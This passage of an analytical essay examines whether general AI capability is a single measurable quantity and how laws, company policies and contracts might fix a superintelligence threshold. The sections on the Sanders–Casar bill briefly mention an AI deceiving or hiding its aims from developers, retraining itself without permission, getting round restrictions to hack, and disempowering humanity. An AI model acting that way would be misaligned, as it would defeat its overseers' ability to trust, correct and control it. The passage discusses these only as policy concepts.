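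The disagreement affects the use of the concept in both design targets and acceptance tests. A team with a design target has to know which of two prototypes is more capable, while a buyer with an acceptance test has to know whether a system is more capable than people. Most of the evidence for a single quantity comes from comparing machines with other machines, so it supports design targets much better than acceptance tests.

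### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, *g*, or general intelligence, explained the pattern. Psychologists developed factor analysis to look for such quantities.

A close relative of the method, principal component analysis, is the easiest to follow. The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, and calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, the differences between test-takers. This sum is the first component. If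 there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, then:

first component's share of the variance = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

With five tests, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance in standardized scores if the tests are unrelated, 60% if every correlation between tests is 0.5, and 92% if every correlation is 0.9. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it typically explains 40% to 60% for people's scores.

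A large first component doesn't prove that the test-takers have one underlying ability. Krakauer makes this distinction and cites a rival explanation that Godfrey Thomson published in 1916. Suppose people have 100 unrelated skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills and correlate at about 0.5, so the first component of five tests will explain about 60% of the variance. The general factor would be as strong as the one in human scores, even though these people have no general ability.

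The method also uses only the differences between test-takers. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks's battery, and a test on which every model scores zero adds nothing to the variance. A factor could account for 90% of the differences between AI models and still leave out an ability that all of them lack.

### Common factors in AI benchmark scores

When researchers treat AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, they usually find a strong common factor. An early exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which analysed 29 models and found three factors, roughly comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found one dominant factor in a much larger sample. The number of parameters explains only 25% of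 the factor's variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), so the factor isn't just a measure of size. A single factor also appears in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance the main factor explains |
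|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different numbers and kinds of tests. Some of the percentages are probably too high. Ilić and Gignac suspect that their benchmarks resembled one another more than the tests in a human battery do. They also point out that people get tired and lose concentration, which makes human scores less consistent.

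Mixing old and new models in a sample also inflates the correlations. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so nearly all benchmarks will correlate strongly in such a sample. When Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

Benchmark scores also correlate across subjects. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A team choosing between two prototypes can therefore learn something about their coding from their mathematics scores. Small differences in scores are less reliable. In *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn that such scores contain substantial measurement noise.

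### Placing many benchmarks on one scale

Individual benchmarks are useful only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by "stitching" benchmarks together. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and assume that:

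score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 would score 93%.

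Two models can be placed on the same capability scale without taking the same test, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The capability numbers also correlate closely with models' time horizons. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on 41 benchmarks.

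This achievement gives a design team a usable measure of progress. Ho and colleagues write that a single number obviously can't capture all of a model's abilities, and that they assumed one for simplicity.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. GPT-5's capability on this scale is 66% higher than GPT-4's, but it would be only 9% higher if 10 were added to both. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100. An index can rank systems, but someone still has to decide how many points count as "greatly" exceeding people.

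Including people in the comparison creates a bigger problem for the formula. If every slope is positive, a contestant with a higher capability must have a higher predicted score on every benchmark. Suppose one system did as badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games as GPT-5.5 and as well on medical puzzles as Microsoft's MAI-DxO. Its game scores would imply a capability lower than people's, and its puzzle scores would imply a higher one. Testing the same doctors on both wouldn't remove the contradiction unless they were also very bad at the games. A scale that works well for comparing machines can therefore fail when comparing machines with people, which is the comparison that defines superintelligence.

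### Why the correlation may not last

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and need separate work, but they improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay to develop them all.

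Some evidence supports the contingent world. Epoch AI found a second component, weaker than the general one, that it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at long tasks with computer tools but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit didn't carry over fully to mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence and considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries a stronger sign.

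Krakauer analysed scores on four benchmarks in separate periods to look for changes over time. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. The last group included the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models are specialising. But with only four models, random scores would often produce a first component of about 64%. When Krakauer instead added models one by one to a single sample, the first component kept its share of the variance above 90%.

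The statistics alone can't rule out either world, and they can't guarantee that the correlation will continue, because it was found in a particular group of models. Most of those models share an architecture, much of their training text and a set of benchmarks that their developers want to do well on. A company could deliberately break the pattern by training a system mainly for biology. Chess skill was a fair sign of wider ability in people, but Deep Blue's engineers produced it in a machine that lacked that wider ability. In Zave and Jackson's relation, "a high score on these tests means high ability elsewhere" is an assumption about the world, and engineers would have to check it again for each new kind of system.

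### The uneven profile of 2026

AI's record in mathematics in 2026 is superhuman by any ordinary standard. Within a few months, AI systems, or people with a great deal of AI help, solved dozens of open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls this unprecedented in the history of science. In November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

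The results are much more than a few lucky finds. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers solve 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through many candidates.

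AI systems did much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The study used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had a strong preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the preference 77% of the time. The model's margin of error is about ten percentage points, so it was clearly worse than the researchers but not clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at general agent tasks.

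*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to a similar weakness in a larger sample. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, which the study compared with what people published in 2026. The models chose the same topics as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

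But "research taste" isn't a single ability either. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them choose the experiments, while a separate AI wrote the code. They compared each model with the best of at least two human experts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the experts to reach the same score (2.3 times as efficient, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much. The tasks gave quick feedback and were easy to score, unlike a choice between two proposals whose results might take years to arrive.

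Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may have uneven profiles, even though the Legg–Hutter score rises smoothly. They expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. An uneven profile is compatible with a strong common factor, because the factor describes how models differ from one another. For example, all of today's models could be better at proofs than at judging proposals, and the best model could still lead in both.

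### Measuring ability above the human level

The contrast between mathematics and research judgement may come partly from how people measure them. Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, doesn't need to be able to find a proof to check it, so it can confirm one that no person could have found. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean certificate. Lean verifies a proof against a formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the problem mathematicians care about.

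TASTE has no equivalent of Lean. Its correct answers are the preferences of human researchers, so a system can get full marks only by agreeing with them. Suppose each researcher independently identifies the better proposal 87% of the time. Two researchers will then agree on about 77% of pairs of proposals, because both will be right on 76% and both wrong on nearly 2%. A perfect judge would match one researcher's choices only 87% of the time. If the researchers shared a bias that made 30% of the recorded preferences wrong, the perfect judge would score 70% and appear worse than the researchers.

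The best model's 60% probably reflects poor judgement, since there is no independent sign that its judgement was better than the graders'. But this kind of test can show only that a system has caught up with its graders, so a buyer couldn't use it as an acceptance test for superintelligence. *IdeaTaste* has a similar limit, because it would count a brilliant idea as a mismatch if no human published it in 2026. Its expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that those ideas were weak rather than overlooked, but this evidence is also limited by the reviewers' judgement. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects people to be unable to evaluate advanced systems on some high-stakes tasks, and wants new methods for evaluating research advice and other work without a single checkable answer.

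Testers can measure performance beyond what graders would recognize by waiting for results. TasteVal scores what the experiments achieve, so a model can beat the experts even if no expert would have chosen its experiments. However, its designers define a model's efficiency by how much computing time it needs to match the experts' best score, so anything it achieves beyond that score doesn't count. Two models that both match the experts after 20 hours get the same efficiency score, even if one then improves twice as much as the other. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier strong model and convert the comparison into a multiple of the experts' efficiency. If the earlier model is 1.5 times as efficient as the experts and a new one is twice as efficient as the earlier model, the new one counts as three times as efficient as the experts, although nobody has compared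 them directly at that level.

Even with objective results, the same models on the same eight tasks show different rates of progress depending on the quantity measured. The best models' ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025 by the efficiency measure, but every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration, by their final scores.

### Averages, minimums and counts

Even with a trustworthy score for every ability, a tester would need a rule for combining the scores. The scores below are invented, but they are uneven, like the 2026 evidence. Each is the system's performance divided by an expert's, so a score of 1 means the two are equal.

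| Domain | System ÷ expert |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 10 |
| Writing software | 2 |
| Designing experiments | 2 |
| Judging proposals | 0.8 |
| Inventing methods | 0.15 |

Common rules give conflicting verdicts on this system:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of system ÷ expert | 2.99 | System well ahead |
| Average of expert ÷ system | 1.80 | Expert well ahead |
| Geometric mean | 1.37 | System slightly ahead |
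| Lowest score | 0.15 | System far behind |
| Number of domains ahead | 3 of 5 | Depends on how many the definition requires |

The first two rows use the same data and the same kind of average but give opposite results. A very large ratio dominates an average, and inverting the ratios gives the system's worst domain the largest one. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five scores, leads to the same conclusion whether or not the ratios are inverted. But it falls to zero if any score is zero, as in Chojecki's index.

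The list of domains matters as much as the rule. If the tester divides mathematics into algebra, geometry and analysis, each with a score of 10, the plain average rises from 2.99 to 4.99 and the system leads in five domains out of seven. It now passes a rule requiring a lead in two-thirds of domains, which it failed before. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in benchmark stitching, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence.

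An engineer can often choose a rule based on how the customer will use the system. If a project needs all five abilities in turn, its success may depend on the weakest one, so the minimum score is informative. A customer who buys separate services can count the domains in which the system is worth paying for. For a safety requirement, the highest score in a dangerous domain matters most, even if the average is low. These uses justify different rules, but they don't establish any one rule as the measure of general intelligence.

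### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

LeCun thinks the search for a general quantity starts from the mistaken belief that human intelligence is general. In an interview in December 2025, he said there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but humans are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

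LeCun answered with a calculation showing that brains can implement only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules for sorting images into two groups. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. A rule can put each image in either group, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules, and the exponent alone is about 10^301,030. LeCun estimated that about 3.2 × 10^15 bits would describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different rules.

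The calculation proves that people aren't universal, which Hassabis had already conceded. It counts every rule equally, and almost all of them are patternless lists that nobody could write down or have any use for. Under Legg and Hutter's scheme, those rules would have almost no weight. People might still be general across the patterned problems they meet, which is closer to what Hassabis means.

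LeCun's point about efficiency is more useful to an engineer. He wrote that a person with unlimited paper could carry out any computation, but that this would be hopelessly slow for most problems. A specification has deadlines and budgets, so an ability too slow to meet them doesn't help. LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes judging systems by how quickly they adapt to important tasks. This replaces one overall score with a learning speed for each task, which a tester can measure. But a system might learn chemistry in an hour and nursing in a year, so this approach needs a rule for combining tasks, just as the definitions the paper criticises do.

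Neither man's position implies a particular pattern of scores. A system might be able to learn anything, as Hassabis argues, and still be much better at whatever its developers trained it on. A collection of specialised abilities could also produce a strong common factor, as in Thomson's explanation.

### What would settle the question

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they couldn't have prepared for, and checking whether the scores follow the general capability scale. The scores should follow it in the deep world, but only weakly or not at all in the contingent world. However, outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Researchers also pay most attention to benchmarks that the top models fail, which could make generalisation look weaker than it is.

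In a cleaner experiment, a developer could take two copies of a model, train one intensively on a single subject such as chemistry, and give both a wide range of unrelated tests. If the trained copy also improved at contract law and planning, that would be evidence of a shared ability. If it improved only at chemistry and related subjects, the correlation between benchmarks would be due more to developers working on everything at once. The experiment would have to cover many subjects, since some skills may transfer and others may not.

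Neither experiment would show that people and machines belong on the same scale. To show that, testers would have to give the same tasks to machines and to people, including experts in each field, and check whether one number per contestant predicts who wins each task. The human samples that Burnell and colleagues propose could supply part of the data. If machines keep winning some comparisons by a wide margin and losing others, predictions based on a single number will keep failing, however strong the common factor among machines.

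If a system outperformed the best people by a wide margin in every domain, it would rank above them by the averages, the minimum and the count, so nobody would need to know whether intelligence is one quantity or many. But Bostrom's definition requires a lead only in "virtually all" domains. If a system falls behind in one, someone has to decide how much that domain counts.

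## Can laws and company safety policies fix a threshold?

If a law bans superintelligence and prosecutors charge a company with building it, a judge or jury has to decide whether the company's system qualifies. They can't leave open how much a weakness in one domain matters. Someone may go to prison over the decision, so a legal trigger needs a more exact definition than a design target does.

The first prominent calls for a ban didn't need a precise threshold. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It asks for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement has no legal force, so signatories could disagree about where "significantly"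 begins. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted it among the reasons for a draft bill, but the bill would have stopped the construction of AI data centres. It defined those by their buildings and equipment, which an inspector can check.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September, legislators in the UK and the US had proposed bills to ban the technology. The American bill includes a definition, criminal penalties and a list of warning signs, so a reader can check how each part would work in a real case.

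### The definition in the Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that people who break the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

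Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by Sanders and Casar, a system can qualify as superintelligence in two ways. It qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

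As a requirement, the comparison with humans is ambiguous and incomplete. It doesn't specify which humans, how many domains make a "broad range", or who sets the test. Suppose a system matches the median adult in 60 domains out of 100. A prosecutor could call 60 a broad range, the defence could answer that the system does worse than a competent specialist in all 60, and both would be using the words normally.

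The definition does specify how far a system must surpass humans, which Bostrom left open. The system only has to "match or exceed" human performance, so it needs no lead. This makes the definition easier to test, but it lowers the standard from superintelligence to something close to AGI. The definition also covers only a "broad range" of domains, while Bostrom's covers "virtually all" of them.

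Press accounts of the bill's unveiling describe a slightly higher standard. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) both refer to AI that "exceeds" human cognition. The difference matters less than it seems to, because a system exactly as good as the people it competes with would come out ahead in about half of all tests by luck, and a slightly better system would legally exceed them. A requirement to *greatly* exceed them would exclude both systems, but the drafters would then have to choose a number.

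Without the phrase about easy modification, a company might evade the ban by training a system, disabling part of it and selling instructions for restoring it. American gun law similarly treats a weapon as a machine gun if someone can "readily" restore it to automatic fire. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court applied this to a gun that needed about eight hours' work in a properly equipped machine shop. A court could also decide how many hours or dollars count as easy for an AI model. But AI developers, unlike a gunsmith who knows which part is missing, often don't know which change would bring out a hidden ability, so they could search for months without establishing that no easy modification exists.

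The part about disempowerment comes from the view that superintelligence is a danger, and it describes the hazard more directly than any comparison with humans. But it has no safe acceptance test, because testers can't let a system try to disempower humanity. They would have to use proxies such as planning and hacking exercises, and the bill's summary doesn't specify how much success on them would be "sufficient". "Undermining" a government is also a much lower standard than disempowering humanity, since a foreign intelligence service could do it with a fairly ordinary system that writes false news stories.

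### The precursor characteristics

The bill also prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason reports is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. Five of them, taken from the accounts in Reason and Roll Call, appear below with a narrow and a broad reading of each.

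| Precursor | A narrow reading | A broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Runs whole research projects without people | Writes the code for one experiment |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Breaks into a well-defended network unaided | Exploits a known flaw in a practice machine |
| "Uplifting" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Enables an amateur to design a working weapon | Saves a chemist an hour in the library |
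| Deceiving humans | Hides its aims from its own developers | Bluffs at poker |
| Modifying its own functions | Retrains itself without permission | Saves a note that changes its later answers |

These are better requirements than the main definition in one respect, because each concerns a specific ability that testers can look for. The weapons and hacking items resemble the thresholds in Google DeepMind's safety plan.

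They still fail several other criteria. The item on AI research isn't singular, since a system could automate research without accelerating it much, or accelerate it greatly while people did most of the work. The item also gives no number for "greatly". The item on deception may not be feasible for any useful language model, because a system that can write dialogue for a convincing liar has most of what it needs to deceive someone. If a court treated "could lead to" as the test and the six items as examples, the category might also include better memory or longer planning, which developers add to ordinary office software.

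A violation is also easier to prove than compliance. The item on AI research covers the *capacity* to automate it, which one success can prove but repeated failures can't rule out. An engineer who wanted to obey the law would need to know how much testing was enough.

### The dispute over drawing the line early

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would criminalize current AI because of what future AI might do. The sponsors' own press release said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both capabilities as precursors, so if the sponsors' description is accurate, the major laboratories would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect.

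The same difficulty affects the main definition. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under a definition that requires a system only to match people, a prosecutor might cite that remark as evidence.

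*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as stopping companies from building machines that people can't control. This aim gives Sanders and Casar a reason for drawing the line early. If the ban began only at a level far beyond human ability, the police might already be unable to stop the first system that broke it. A ban on development has to take effect while people can still enforce it, which requires warning signs that come before the danger. Casar also argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

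This is a good argument for covering precursors but a weaker one for calling human-level AI "superintelligence". A legislature can ban AGI, and some supporters of the bill may want that, but voters and engineers should then be able to see the ban in the text. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but a system that helped discover drugs might well show one of the six characteristics.

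The disagreement is partly about what should happen when a system reaches a precursor. Many false alarms are tolerable if an early warning leads to an inspection, but not if it leads to prison. The bill prohibits both superintelligence and precursors, and Schlangen notes that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

In November Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Schlangen points out that the September bill uses this more exact-sounding term once and never defines it. Drafters would still have to decide whether an AI that writes 90% of a laboratory's code under human direction is improving itself. Courts are unlikely to settle the broader bill's wording soon because, as Cappelletti reports, it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

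### "Super Intelligence" as the government's name for AI

While Congress considered a ban on superintelligence, President Donald Trump made "superintelligence" the official name for technology that the government already uses. Trump told the United Nations in September that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". On 29 September he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order's purpose as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence".

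Under the executive order, the executive branch must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and the government "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting (Federal Register, quoted in Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). But the order defines Super Intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts.

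That definition, which govinfo publishes as section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. An email filter meets this definition, so it counts as a super intelligence in the executive branch's current vocabulary. Someone gives the filter the objective of blocking junk, it predicts which messages are junk, and its decisions change what reaches the inbox.

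This definition works fairly well in law because two officials would usually agree on what it covers, but it is too broad to single out anything far beyond human ability. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that the president's new term was already a technical term with a different meaning. If Congress adopted both the order's vocabulary and the Sanders–Casar ban, one federal document could encourage schools to teach with super intelligence while another could make building it punishable by prison. Lawyers would manage by looking up the definition in each document, as engineers use a project's glossary instead of a dictionary, but the public might be confused.

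The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Usage was still inconsistent in December. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies continued to write "AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, retitled its main page on the subject, but the page, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), still links to its "AI Risk Management Framework".

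### Three substitutes for a definition

Lawmakers and companies can avoid much of this trouble by attaching duties to something other than superintelligence. They have mostly used three substitutes.

| Substitute | What decides | When a developer knows the answer | A common way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | The number of operations used in training | Before training starts | Ability rises without more operations |
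| Capability threshold | Test results and someone's judgement of them | After training, unless a forecast is enough | The tests miss an ability, or a company judges itself leniently |
| Expert panel | A verdict on one system | After the panel reports | The experts start from different definitions |

### Compute limits

Training a model takes a countable number of arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total as:

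operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training text

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. During training, each parameter takes part in about two operations per word fragment to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That model would exceed the EU AI Act's limit of 10^25 but not the 10^26 limit in the American bill S. 2938. A developer can do the calculation before buying any chips, and an auditor can check it against hardware records. No definition of superintelligence can be verified nearly as well.

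The number of operations is still only a proxy for ability. If better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 within three years and four months. A law with a fixed limit would gradually stop covering the systems it was written for. A developer can also train a model just below the limit and let it work for longer on each question after release. And a narrow model for designing proteins might be dangerous at a small fraction of either limit.

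The EU's AI Act targets general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the comparison is with other models, the standard rises as they improve. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to qualify, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below that number, or change the number. Qualifying doesn't ban a model, but it brings duties such as testing, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents.

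Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would similarly require systems above 10^26 operations to enter a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket. The bill defines artificial superintelligence separately, partly by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. That definition has a limited role in the bill's text, on congress.wiki. The programme would help Congress judge whether tested systems might reach superintelligence, and would draw up options, including nationalisation, in case that seemed likely.

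Using compute to choose which systems to test is much safer than using it to choose which to ban. Suppose that 20 of 100 new models exceed the compute limit, and that five of the 100 are dangerous, including four above the limit. A ban would outlaw 16 harmless models, while a testing rule would only add the cost of testing them unnecessarily. Either rule would miss the fifth dangerous model, so regulators also need a way to examine systems below the limit.

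### Capability thresholds and Anthropic's forecast

A threshold based on what a system can do tracks the hazard more closely than one based on the number of operations in its training. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of evidence about cyberattacks, regardless of that number. But someone has to judge the evidence, and as of November 2026, the most consequential judgement concerned a company's pace of research.

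Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development, whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

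Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published an outside estimate based partly on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

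The two statements are compatible, because "twice as fast" doesn't by itself show whether a threshold has been met. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.4. AI therefore makes research about 1.43 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.4), well short of double. A policy that applies when the total pace doubles would take effect, but one that requires AI itself to double the pace would not. The estimate also leaves out work that is hard to specify, where AI may help less.

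Including expected progress in a safety requirement gives a company more time to build safeguards. If the company waits for measurements, it may need the safeguards before they are ready. However, outsiders can check a measurement much more easily than an expectation. Anthropic accepted that the threshold applied because of its forecast, which is some evidence of good faith, but a company with the same data and a more convenient forecast could have concluded that the threshold did not apply. METR's access reduced this problem but did not remove it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

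The US government has tried to take the judgement away from companies while keeping the test secret. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, an executive order of June 2026 has a working group develop a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "frontier". Because developers who join the voluntary scheme can't see the threshold, they can't train a model to score just below it, but they also can't design to it. The order therefore lets them ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify, without showing them the definition.

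### Expert panels and the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

When no formula seems adequate, the parties to a contract can leave the decision to experts. OpenAI and Microsoft did this in their October 2025 agreement, which relies on a panel to verify that AGI has been reached. Previously, OpenAI could declare AGI on its own. Under the new terms, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 even if the panel verified AGI sooner.

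A panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the contract was written, such as a system that passes every benchmark but fails at ordinary office work. It can also notice when a company has met the terms of a formula but not its purpose. But Aguilera Briones found that the same claim about AGI can pass under one definition and fail under another. The choice of panel members could therefore decide the result before they had seen any evidence. An engineer at OpenAI could not have worked out from the announcement which abilities would end the payments.

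OpenAI and Microsoft made the question less important in April 2026, when they revised their agreement so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. The companies had billions of dollars at stake and access to any expert they wanted, and they chose terms that an accountant can apply. This suggests that they saw little value in keeping the trigger, but it doesn't prove that AGI is undefinable, since they had other commercial reasons to renegotiate.

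### Rules, standards and advance notice

A defender of the Sanders–Casar bill could reply that this asks too much of a statute. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 75 miles an hour, from a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Courts have applied standards of reasonable care for centuries without numerical limits. Each case clarifies the standard a little, as *Smith* did for machine guns, and a standard can cover dangers its drafters never imagined. On this view, "superintelligence" could start vague and become precise as courts apply it.

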